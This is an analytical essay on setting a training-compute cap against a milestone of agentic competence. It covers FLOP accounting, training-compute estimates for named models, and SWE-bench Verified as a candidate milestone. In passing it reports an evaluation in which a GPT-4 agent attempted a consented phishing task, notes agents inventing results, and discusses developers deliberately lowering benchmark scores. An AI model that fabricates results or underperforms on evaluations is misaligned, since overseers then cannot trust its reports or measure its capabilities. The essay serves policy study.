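# Which milestone of agentic competence should a training-compute cap be set against?

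## How a compute cap is calibrated to a milestone

A training-compute cap is a legal limit on the amount of computation a developer may use to train an AI model. Advocates of "tool AI", meaning AI that answers and assists under human direction, want such a cap so that people can keep these tools while nobody builds capable autonomous agents, which pursue goals through long chains of their own actions. No theory gives the amount of computation at which a model becomes a competent agent, so the cap has to be based on what existing models could do and how much computation developers used to train each one.

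### Training compute and the case for capping it

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Training means feeding the model data and adjusting the parameters until its predictions improve, and every adjustment takes arithmetic. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to produce it. Engineers measure hardware speed in FLOP per second. The law-review article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares the total to the distance a car has travelled and the hardware speed to the reading on its speedometer. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of one Nvidia A100, an AI processor that runs at 312 trillion FLOP per second and so performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. A training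 run of 10^25 FLOP would therefore take about 53,000 of these chips running at full speed for a week.

A compute cap bans training runs above a set number of FLOP. Governments have mostly used such figures as thresholds that trigger obligations instead. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer whose model exceeds the threshold must notify the authorities, evaluate the model and guard against serious risks, and may then proceed.

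The argument for a ban rests on timing. A developer can estimate a planned model's training compute from its design and the amount of data, and Heim and Koessler note that developers already do this because large runs cost millions of dollars. A capability test needs a model that is at least partly trained, which is late for anyone who wants certain systems never to exist. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) argues that once a company has built a powerful system at great expense, the pressure to use it will be enormous, and somebody may leak or steal it. He also wants any prohibition to be clearly defined and practical to enforce. Compute meets both requirements because AI chips are scarce and expensive, only a handful of companies make them, and an auditor can count the operations the chips perform.

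*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes that developers compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) replies that this measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model skills such as writing code and solving problems. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes fixing the shares of compute that companies must spend on outside customers and on published safety work, or limiting how capable a model they may use to automate AI research. These schemes aim to slow the most advanced developers, whereas tool-only advocates want a threshold that a planned training run either crosses or does not.

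The main objection to drawing that line in FLOP is that compute is only indirectly related to danger. Compute correlates with a model's prediction error, error with capability, and capability with risk, but Heim and Koessler stress that none of these correlations is perfect. They conclude that a compute figure should serve as a first filter, with closer tests deciding what happens next. They add that stricter requirements should have higher thresholds, and since a ban is about as strict as a requirement gets, their reasoning favours a high number. Aguirre, however, concedes that a compute limit is a blunt tool and that "unless it is quite low" it probably will not stop AI powerful enough to disrupt society. Calibration is an attempt to determine, using evidence, how low the cap must be and what people would lose at that level.

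### The procedure, with invented numbers

Setting a cap by experience takes five steps:

1. Choose a milestone, an observable test of agentic competence, and fix a pass mark.
2. List the models that have reached the pass mark.
3. Find the training compute of each, under a single counting rule.
4. Take the figure for either the first model to pass or the cheapest, meaning the one with the least training compute. This is the calibration point.
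5. Reduce the calibration point by a safety margin.

Suppose the milestone is finishing at least 50 of 100 office tasks without help, and four imaginary models have taken the test.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Tasks finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Year 1 | 4 × 10^25 | 30 |
| B | Year 2 | 10^26 | 55 |
| C | Year 3 | 3 × 10^26 | 80 |
| D | Year 4 | 5 × 10^24 | 52 |

If the calibration point is the training compute of the first model to pass, it is Model B's 10^26. If it is the least training compute used by any model that passed, it is Model D's 5 × 10^24, which is twenty times lower. The calibration point is then divided by a margin, because the figures span several orders of magnitude (factors of ten). A tenfold margin gives a cap of 10^25 in the first case and 5 × 10^23 in the second.

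The higher of these caps would allow Model D, which passes the milestone with half the permitted compute. Model A used eight times as much compute as Model D and failed. The compute needed to pass is not fixed, because developers learn to get more out of each FLOP. The first model to pass shows how much compute was enough with the methods of its day, but its developer may have used more than necessary. The model that passed with the least compute gives a closer estimate of the true minimum, though that estimate would fall if a later model passed with less.

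A margin is meant to cover future falls in the compute needed to reach the milestone. Heim and Koessler suggest a buffer of about an order of magnitude for improvements in post-training, the work done on a model after it has learned to predict text. They cite estimates that this work can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Better training algorithms also reduce the margin. According to research cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, they have improved language models as much as doubling compute every nine months would, a pace that would use up a tenfold margin in two and a half years. A cap that is never lowered would therefore allow more capable models every year, so Aguirre wants an agency with the power to lower it.

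The counting rule in the third step can also change the answer. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, the first and traditionally much larger stage, in which the model learns to predict text. Aguirre would also count fine-tuning, data preparation and, if a small model learned from a larger model's output, the larger model's training. If Model D had learned from Model C, his rule would count 3.05 × 10^26 FLOP for Model D. Model D would then have the highest compute in the table instead of the lowest, and Model B would set the calibration point on either choice.

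### Acting, finishing, and being worth using

The first step is harder than it looks because "useful agentic competence" combines three conditions that can be met years apart. The first is that a model can act in a loop, choosing actions and receiving their results. The second is that it reliably finishes the tasks it starts, and the third is that people find it worth using.

Acting in a loop is a low bar. In the spring of 2023, within weeks of OpenAI releasing GPT-4, programmers published Auto-GPT and BabyAGI, which let a language model set itself subtasks and work through them. For *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) at the testing group ARC Evals, now called METR, built and closely examined four agents of this kind, three based on versions of GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude. In each, a scaffold (the software around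 the model) sent the model a goal and a list of possible actions. The model produced reasoning and then an action, such as a command to run or a page to open. The scaffold executed the action, added the outcome to the model's next input, and repeated the cycle until the agent returned an answer or was clearly stuck.

The four agents each attempted twelve tasks, which ranged from finding a password in a file system to retraining a language model to handle longer texts. All four found the password, two made a phone call through an online service, two looked up an election figure on Wikipedia, and one listed the BBC's most-read articles. In total, they completed nine of 48 runs. No agent managed to set up a Bitcoin wallet or count the dogs in a picture. Agents invented results, misread errors and repeated themselves. One agent ended up in a repetitive loop on more than half of the tasks it didn't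 finish.

In one run, a GPT-4 agent took over a hundred actions with little intervention from its overseers but did not finish its task, which was to obtain a student's university password with a fraudulent email (the student had consented, and the testers intercepted any messages). The agent split the job into a dozen or more smaller ones, but it researched the wrong person, who shared the student's name, and made an unconvincing copy of the Harvard login page. It ended up repeatedly clicking the wrong element on a web host's sign-up form. GPT-4 agents also usually failed on WebArena, a test from the same year in which agents operate working websites. The survey *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023) gives a success rate of 10.59 percent for the best GPT-4 agent.

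If the milestone were acting in a loop, GPT-4 would meet it. A cap set at that milestone would outlaw the kind of chat assistant that tool-only advocates want to keep, and Aguirre himself lists GPT-4 as a system without strong autonomy.

Finishing a task is harder because errors compound. Aguirre notes that an agent that gets each step right 97 percent of the time will complete a 20-step task only about half the time (0.97^20 is 0.54). At 90 percent per step, it will succeed 12 percent of the time. To finish nine such tasks in ten, it needs about 99.5 percent accuracy per step. The calculation is too pessimistic because it assumes that any mistake ruins the task. Even the 2023 agents recovered from some mistakes, especially when an error message was informative. But the calculation helps explain why agents that got many steps right completed so few tasks.

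Whether an agent is worth using depends on its success rate, its price, how hard its work is to check and how much harm its failures do. An agent that fails half the time may still save a programmer hours if an automatic test can reject the bad results in seconds, while one that succeeds 95 times in 100 may be useless for sending bank transfers. The evidence for this third idea therefore comes from what people choose to delegate as well as from test scores. It is arguably the closest of the three to the ordinary meaning of "useful", but also the one that depends most on things other than the model.

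### What a milestone has to measure

The systems that worry tool-only advocates are a subset of agents. Aguirre argues that the risk is most acute in systems that combine autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). A self-driving car has autonomy without generality, while AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, has only intelligence. He proposes stricter safety rules for systems that are "strong" in more of these properties. A system has strong autonomy if it can perform many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight, or could easily be made to. It has strong generality if it can perform a wide range of tasks, including ones it wasn't specifically trained for, and can learn new ones. It has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best.

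This sorts the clear cases, but it contains no test or pass mark. It leaves undefined how many steps are "many", what success rate counts as being able to perform them, and how much oversight is significant. The word "easily" is the biggest problem, because it makes a model's status depend on scaffolds that nobody has written yet. The ARC Evals results are consistent with the view that GPT-4 lacked strong autonomy, but Kinniment and colleagues warned that they had measured only four particular agents, and that better scaffolding or further training of the same models could yield more dangerous ones. Aguirre also observes that greatly increasing one of the three properties tends to increase the others, so a very general and capable system may be difficult to keep from becoming autonomous. If he is right, no compute figure will cleanly separate tools from agents, and any cap low enough to stop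 the agents will also block some tools.

A milestone has to supply the missing measurement, and above all it has to be relevant to the capability people fear. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) sets a comparable condition for deciding which uses of compute to restrict, namely that restricting them must substantially slow AI progress. For a milestone, the equivalent condition is that models which pass can pursue long tasks unattended in realistic conditions. The ARC Evals tasks suit this purpose well, since the testers chose tasks that an agent able to copy itself and survive in the wild could almost certainly do. Exam questions are a poor choice because a model can answer them without taking any action.

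The same tasks would make a poor legal standard because their results are hard to repeat. Each agent had one run at each task, human judges graded the outcome, some tasks relied on live websites, and ARC Evals did not release the code for its agents. With only twelve tasks, one lucky run moves the score by eight percentage points. Larger test sets with automatic grading give steadier scores, but they tend to be further from real work. The funder Open Philanthropy judged capability evaluations "not on track" for the role that policy assigns to them, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". That difficulty is less of a problem for calibrating a cap than for revising it later, because calibration looks back at weaker models that older tests could still tell apart.

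A milestone should be hard to game in both directions. Before a cap exists, developers want high scores, and a model tuned to the test may pass without the underlying ability, which lowers the calibration point. Once regulators use the milestone to revise a cap, developers have a reason to score low. Heim and Koessler think a developer could lower a benchmark score without giving up much capability, whereas cutting compute generally reduces capability. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) also describes perplexity as gameable, though less so than a developer's written case that its model is safe. Lifland and colleagues recommend private test questions as a partial remedy.

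Finally, the result must be traceable to a particular model, because a cap applies to a model's training compute, while a score depends on both the model and its scaffold. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) makes separate forecasts for agents whose scaffolds, tools and prompts have been optimised a little and a lot, because this optimisation raises scores. Scores can also differ between versions of a model. Kinniment and colleagues found that the GPT-4 released by OpenAI completed a few more tasks than a pre-release version, and they suggest fine-tuning as a possible cause. Each entry in the list of passing models therefore needs the exact version and scaffold beside the score, so that the FLOP figure can be matched to the right training run.

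## What is known about the training compute of the relevant models

The training-compute figures behind any calibration point differ greatly in quality. Some developers publish enough about a model for anyone to calculate the total. The companies behind the strongest models mostly keep secret both the total and the facts needed to calculate it, so outsiders have to infer it from leaked hardware details, remarks about cost or test scores. A figure may therefore be disclosed by the developer, calculated from facts the developer disclosed, or estimated by outsiders.

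### Counting from parameters and tokens

The standard calculation needs two inputs, the number of active parameters (N) and the number of tokens (D), the word fragments that the model reads in training. Training compute is then approximately

C = 6 × N × D.

The six comes from the two passes that training makes over each token. In the forward pass, the model makes its prediction, and every active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which is 2 FLOP. In the backward pass, the training program works out how to change each parameter to reduce the error. This takes about twice as much arithmetic, or 4 FLOP, because the program has to calculate how the error depends on each layer's inputs as well as on its parameters.

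The word "active" matters because many recent models are mixtures of experts. Such a model holds many separate blocks of parameters and sends each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the calculation is

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

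Anyone who put all 671 billion parameters into the formula would get an answer 18 times too high.

DeepSeek also reported its chip usage, which provides a check on the formula's estimate. Pretraining took 2.664 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, each of which can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. The theoretical maximum for the run was therefore 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The formula's estimate is about a third of that, which is ordinary for a large run.

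The formula leaves out some of the arithmetic that relates tokens to one another, and it covers only pretraining. An estimate for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3, must also include reinforcement learning. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of AI models, estimates that the reinforcement learning of R1-Zero, an experimental sibling of R1, used one-fifth as much compute as V3's pretraining. Adding that fifth gives 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP for R1. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international ban on large training runs, gives about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*.

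Smaller models can take much less. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose design the company reused for a coding model, has 30.5 billion parameters, of which 3.3 billion are active. According to Alibaba's technical report, the Qwen3 models read about 36 trillion tokens, so this one took

6 × (3.3 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12) ≈ 7.1 × 10^23 FLOP,

or less than a quarter of DeepSeek-V3's total despite more than twice as much text. The same arithmetic gives a rough scale for the small open-weight coding models of 2026 (open-weight means that anyone can download the parameters). With 3 to 30 billion active parameters and as much text as Qwen3, such a model would take between 6.5 × 10^23 and 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP. A developer who used twice the text would double those numbers.

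OpenAI disclosed that training gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released in August 2025, took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, which are about as fast as the H800 at this kind of arithmetic. If the chips ran at 40 percent of their maximum speed, the total was 3 × 10^24 FLOP. MIRI uses a figure of about 5 × 10^24, which would require the chips to have run closer to their maximum speed or done some of the work in faster 8-bit arithmetic.

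### Estimating the closed models

Outsiders can apply the same hardware method to a closed model if they know roughly which chips its developer used and for how long. According to leaked details, GPT-4 was trained on about 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, at about a third of the chips' maximum speed. Each chip's maximum is 312 trillion FLOP per second, so the total comes to between 1.9 and 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI lists 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, also estimated from hardware and duration, and labels the figure "low-precision".

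The training compute of xAI's Grok 4 is less certain. Epoch AI estimates that training took 246 million H100-hours, based on what is known about its predecessor, Grok 3, and an assumption about how far xAI scaled up. Epoch's total of approximately 5 × 10^26 FLOP would mean that the chips ran at more than half of their maximum 16-bit speed. If they ran at 40 percent of that maximum, the total would be 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

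There is too little hardware information to calculate the training compute of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet directly, so Epoch AI estimates it from their test scores. For each test, it fits a curve relating compute to score for models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute that corresponds to the closed model's score. The final estimate is the median across the tests. When Epoch tried this on models whose true compute it knew, leaving each out of the fitting in turn, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. In one of the worst cases, DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP when the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24.

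An average error of 2.2 is tolerable when the question is whether a cap should be 10^24 or 10^26. The bigger problem is that the method is partly circular for calibrating a cap. If Epoch infers a model's compute from its high scores, that figure is not independent evidence of how much compute high scores require. The method also tends to overstate the compute of an unusually efficient developer, because a model that gets more out of each FLOP looks like one that used more of them. Epoch accepts a version of this point, and declined to estimate the compute of Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro from its scores because algorithms had improved since the models it used to fit its curves.

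Epoch estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, with a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26, based on Anthropic's indication that training cost "a few tens of millions of dollars". The central figure is close to the 3.6 × 10^25 that Epoch estimates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet from test scores. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), later data from Anthropic show that the two models have nearly identical pretraining loss, or prediction error. That would be expected if they shared most of their pretraining, but it doesn't prove that they used equal compute.

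The methods can also give very different estimates. Epoch AI estimates from test scores that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, was trained with 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimates that the training run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 40 percent of maximum speed, those chips would perform 1.2 to 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP, two to nine times the first estimate. The hardware evidence is more direct, and Epoch AI prefers it for estimating what the run cost.

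Epoch AI concludes that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on improving post-training, but GPT-4.5's own total is so uncertain that this bound is loose. The training compute of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 is even harder to estimate. Epoch does not estimate reasoning models' training compute from their scores, since part of their performance comes from thinking for longer when they answer. It expects that o3 started from a base at least as capable as GPT-4o, and thinks that reasoning training for o1, the model before o3, probably used less than a tenth of the compute of GPT-4o's pretraining. If o3 had the same base and ten times as much reasoning training as o1, its total would be between about 4 and 8 × 10^25 FLOP.

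### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic said that most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the state of the art, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, made the statement in his article on pacing, and co-founder Sam McCandlish repeated it on social media. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report by IT之家, McCandlish said that some of the models were well below that level. He also conceded that publishing the information put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage.

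The total includes post-training, as a forum user pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), citing a clarification from McCandlish. This makes the statement more informative than a bound on pretraining alone, but it is still only an upper bound on an unnamed majority of models. It doesn't directly cover Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, and the largest models of 2026 could have exceeded it. Anthropic benefits from looking efficient, but it also backs a lower reporting threshold that McCandlish expects to affect Anthropic more than most companies.

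Vladimir Nesov, who regularly publishes detailed estimates of training runs on the forum LessWrong, revised his figures in a reply to backslashN. He had guessed that the Claude Opus 4 series began with a pretraining run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP. His inputs were about 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens of text for each of them, or 78 trillion tokens in total. He now favours about 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens for each, or 27 trillion tokens. The standard formula turns these inputs into

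6 × (450 × 10^9) × (27 × 10^12) ≈ 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is a quarter of the earlier figure.

To make the smaller model fit, Nesov also had to lower his assumption about how much of the time the chips do useful work, from 60 or 70 percent to perhaps 40. He checks his guesses about a model's size against the price Anthropic charges and the profit it probably makes. A smaller model costs less to run, so at the same price and profit the chips must be doing useful work less of the time. The new estimate is a set of guesses that fit together, and other sets would fit too. It is similar in scale to Epoch AI's figure for the earlier Claude Opus 4, which was 1.5 × 10^26, with a likely range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Epoch marked that whole entry "speculative".

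Nesov thinks the Opus models from 4.5 to 4.8 were probably trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. He reads the disclosure as compatible with higher totals for Anthropic's larger models, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, and probably for Opus 5.5. In one example he supposes that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which is the weakest figure in the table below.

### The figures side by side

The ranges for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet extend above and below the estimates by the average error of Epoch's method, so the true values could lie outside them. The totals include post-training compute where an estimate exists, but exclude compute used for teacher models and experiments.

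| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Standing | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.9–2.4 × 10^25 | Estimated | Leaked chip numbers and duration |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25 (1.7–8.4 × 10^25) | Estimated | Test scores |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10^25 (1.6–7.9 × 10^25) | Estimated | Test scores |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10^25 (1.1–10 × 10^25) | Estimated | Anthropic's remarks on cost |
| o3 | 4–8 × 10^25 | Estimated | Supposes GPT-4o as the base |
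| GPT-5 | Below GPT-4.5, itself 0.6–6 × 10^26 | Estimated | Test scores and hardware for GPT-4.5 |
| Grok 4 | 3.5–5 × 10^26 | Estimated | Chip-hours scaled up from Grok 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | About 7 × 10^25 (earlier guess 3 × 10^26) | Estimated | Nesov's revised inputs, pretraining only |
| Claude Mythos and Fable | Perhaps 3 × 10^26 | Estimated | Nesov's supposition for Fable 5.0 |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | Below 10^26 | Disclosed | Anthropic's statement |
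| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Computed | Parameters and tokens |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10^24 | Computed | V3 plus Epoch's estimate for reinforcement learning |
| gpt-oss-120b | 3–5 × 10^24 | Computed | Chip-hours |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7 × 10^23 | Computed | Parameters and tokens, pretraining only |
| Small open-weight coding models of 2026 | 0.65–6.5 × 10^24 | Illustrative | 3–30 billion active parameters, 36 trillion tokens |

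The most reliable compute figures are for the open-weight models at the bottom of the table. This matters when choosing between the first model to pass a milestone and the one trained with the least compute. The first is usually a closed model from a leading company, and the estimate of its training compute may be wrong by a factor of two to four. The one trained with the least compute is more likely to be an open-weight model whose pretraining compute anyone can calculate, but if it learned from a larger model, that calculation can miss most of the compute behind it.

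### What counts as training compute

A developer and a regulator who agree on every fact about a model could still report different training-compute totals if they count different work. Epoch AI counts pretraining and post-training but excludes supporting work such as generating training data. Its count is broader than Heim and Koessler's, which covers only pretraining, and narrower than Aguirre's. MIRI, whose proposed treaty relies on compute limits, acknowledges that the accounting still has technical ambiguities.

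Post-training used to account for little of a model's training compute. DeepSeek reported that it took 5,000 of V3's 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 0.2 percent. For R1-Zero, reinforcement learning added 20 percent to training compute, and Epoch AI found that the compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months. Slides at Grok 4's launch suggested that its reinforcement learning took about as much compute as its pretraining. If so, a rule that counts only pretraining would miss about half of Grok 4's training compute.

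The compute used in reinforcement learning is also harder to estimate. The model generates many attempts at a problem, a grader scores them, and training adjusts the parameters to make the successful attempts more likely. Generating an attempt takes only the forward pass, at about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, while training on it takes the full 6. Applying the standard formula to all the tokens therefore overstates the total if the developer discards many attempts. Chips also tend to do less useful arithmetic per hour during generation, so an estimate from chip-hours must assume lower utilization than for pretraining.

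Continued pretraining makes it unclear where a training run begins. A developer can take an existing base model, resume pretraining on more text, and release the result under a new name. Nesov suspects that both OpenAI and Anthropic do this. He guesses that Fable 5.2, for example, is Fable 5.0 with more training. A cumulative count includes all compute since the first token and can be far larger than a count of the new run alone. The same choice arises whenever a developer builds on an earlier model, as with R1. If R1's reinforcement learning used as much compute as R1-Zero's, that stage took about 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP, a sixth of the cumulative total. A rule that counted each run separately would let a developer reach any total by splitting training into several runs. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts V3 and R1 as a single model, which avoids double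 counting in a forecast but would not work for a milestone that one of them passes and the other fails.

Number formats can change an estimate of training compute by a factor of two or more. Chips can store the numbers in a calculation with 16 bits (a common format is BF16) or with 8 bits (FP8), which is less precise but faster. An H100 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, and Nesov puts the ratio at 4.4 for Nvidia's newer Rubin chips. The format therefore affects estimates from chip-hours, but not estimates from parameters and tokens, which count operations whatever their precision. Nesov's earlier figure for Opus assumed the equivalent of 50,000 H100s working in FP8, and his new one assumes 25,000 in BF16. Halving both the number of chips and their speed explains the whole fourfold reduction. A cap written in plain FLOP would also treat 8-bit and 16-bit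 operations as equal, even though a cluster can do far more 8-bit operations in the same time.

By far the largest differences come from distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". Distillation uses compute to train the student, train the teacher, and run the teacher to produce the outputs. In an early example that Epoch AI describes, DistilBERT kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities and took 3 percent as much compute to train. Including the teacher's training would multiply DistilBERT's total by more than 30.

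Qwen3-30B-A3B is also a student. After pretraining, Alibaba trained it to imitate one of two larger Qwen3 models, one with 22 billion active parameters and the other with about 33 billion. Both were also pretrained on 36 trillion tokens, so the formula gives roughly 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP for the first and 7.1 × 10^24 for the second. Including either teacher's compute raises the small model's total from 7 × 10^23 to between 5 and 8 × 10^24 FLOP, eight to eleven times as much, which puts it above DeepSeek-V3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet needs no such correction because, according to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, its training didn't involve a larger or more expensive model.

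The argument for counting the teacher's training compute toward the student's total is that the student could not have reached its level with so little compute without the teacher. A cap that ignored teachers would also allow developers to use one large model, perhaps built before the cap took effect, to train any number of capable small ones. However, one teacher may have dozens of students, and adding its full compute to each student's total counts the same FLOP many times. A student's developer may also be unable to find out the teacher's total, especially if the developer buys the teacher's outputs from a competitor. Which figure to use when setting the cap depends on what the cap is supposed to prevent. If existing large models will remain available as teachers, the student's own compute is the relevant figure, because that is all a new developer would need.

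Synthetic data, meaning text that one model writes so that another can learn from it, is a looser form of the same thing. Epoch AI notes that the EU's AI Act includes the generation of synthetic data in training compute, whereas President Biden's executive order on AI, no longer in force, did not. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on applying the Act to general-purpose models still count it. For Microsoft's phi-4, which relied unusually heavily on text from GPT-4o, generating that text made up about a quarter of the pretraining compute budget. With 14 billion parameters and about 10 trillion tokens, phi-4 took roughly 8 × 10^23 FLOP to train, and Epoch's estimate for training GPT-4o itself is about 45 times that.

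None of these totals include experiments. Before a company starts a large training run, it does many smaller ones to find the best methods, which improve the released model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the leading companies use a lot of compute this way. Epoch AI thinks that counting experiments would probably put GPT-5 above GPT-4.5 in development compute, reversing their order, because OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

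## Software repair: passing half of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench tests whether AI models can fix bugs in real software. Developers have published scores on it since 2023, and a score of 50 percent on its best-known version, SWE-bench Verified, is probably the simplest candidate for a milestone. A model that reaches that score has found and fixed 250 bugs in large, unfamiliar codebases. That sounds like useful agentic competence, although later checks on the benchmark give some reasons for doubt.

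### How the test works

Many open-source projects keep their code in repositories on the website GitHub. Anyone who finds a fault can describe it there in an "issue". A programmer with a fix submits it as a "pull request", and a maintainer, one of the people who run the project, decides whether to merge it into the main code.

In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) turned these records into a test. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular projects written in Python. They kept those that a maintainer had merged and that both resolved an issue and changed the project's tests (short programs that check whether the code behaves as it should). They then ran the tests with and without each fix and kept only the cases where the fix made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

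In each task, the model receives the issue text and the repository as it stood before the fix. It must produce a patch, a set of changes to the code. The grader applies the patch and runs two sets of tests that the model never sees. One set failed before the original fix and passed after it, so it shows whether the patch solves the problem. The other set passed both before and after, so it shows whether the patch broke anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

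One task comes from SymPy, an algebra library. A user reported that a function named kernS crashed on the expression (2\*x)/(x-1) because the code used a variable before giving it a value. The bug report includes three lines of code that trigger the crash. An agent can run those lines to see the error, search the repository for the function, find the path where the variable never gets a value, and rewrite that code. The hidden test runs kernS on the same expression and checks that the answer is 2\*x/(x-1), so any repair that works will pass, however the agent wrote it.

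Many of the original tasks were less fair. In one, from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the issue described a function that ignored a setting called "copy". The hidden test required the function to warn users that the setting was obsolete, in the exact words programmers had chosen in a later discussion. An agent that saw only the issue had almost no chance of guessing that wording.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the company and the benchmark's creators removed such cases. They had 93 Python developers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three reviewers per task, and dropped a task if any of the three found a serious problem. The reviewers flagged 38.3 percent for vague descriptions and 61.1 percent for tests that might reject valid solutions. In all, they dropped 68.3 percent of the tasks, and the 500 in SWE-bench Verified come from the rest.

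Most of these 500 tasks are small. The reviewers estimated that an experienced engineer would need less than 15 minutes for 196 of them and more than an hour for only 45. A model could reach 50 percent by solving those 196 and 54 of the others. Nearly half of the tasks (231) come from a single project, the web framework Django.

### From 2 percent to 80

In 2023, the best model that Jimenez and colleagues tested, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96 percent of the tasks. A search program picked out files that shared words with the issue, and the model wrote a patch from those files in one go rather than working as an agent. In almost half of the tasks, the search program found none of the files that needed editing, even when it could pass along 27,000 tokens of code.

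In April 2024, a Princeton team that included Jimenez and Yang released SWE-agent, a scaffold that let GPT-4 Turbo open files, edit them and run tests. It solved 12.5 percent of the full benchmark, compared with 1.3 percent for the same model under the older method. That August, OpenAI reported 33.2 percent for GPT-4o on the new Verified subset, using a scaffold called Agentless. Agentless takes the model through a fixed sequence of steps instead of letting it choose what to do next, so the score is evidence of GPT-4o's skill at repairs but provides little evidence of its competence as an agent.

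On 22 October 2024, Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and reported a score of 49.0 percent, up from 33.4 percent for the June version. This time the model worked as an agent. Anthropic gave it one tool for running commands and another for editing files, and let it decide the order of work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed four months later with 62.3 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 74.9 percent in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached 80.9 percent that November.

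The table applies four pass marks to the main scores that developers reported for their own models, with one attempt at each task.

| Pass mark | First model to pass | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | October 2024 | 49.0% |
| 50% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 62.3% |
| 60% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 62.3% |
| 80% | Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 80.9% |

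Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49 percent, five tasks short of the milestone. If the 500 tasks were a random sample of software repairs, the margin of error on that score would be about 4.4 points either way, much larger than the one-point shortfall. Within weeks, the same model scored 53 percent with the open-source scaffold OpenHands. A regulator who accepted that result would date the milestone to autumn 2024.

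The higher marks are just as sensitive to the rules. OpenAI released o3-mini three weeks before Claude 3.7 Sonnet and reported 61 percent with an in-house scaffold but 39 percent with Agentless. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 72.7 percent in May 2025 with one attempt at each task, and 80.2 percent when Anthropic selected the best of several attempts. OpenAI announced a score of 71.7 percent for o3 in December 2024, four months before the public could use the model. A legal milestone would have to specify the scaffold, the number of attempts and what counts as a release.

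All this affects the milestone's date more than its training compute. The compute estimates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are almost identical, and the estimate for Opus 4.5 is only about twice as high, a difference within the uncertainty of the figures.

### The small models that followed

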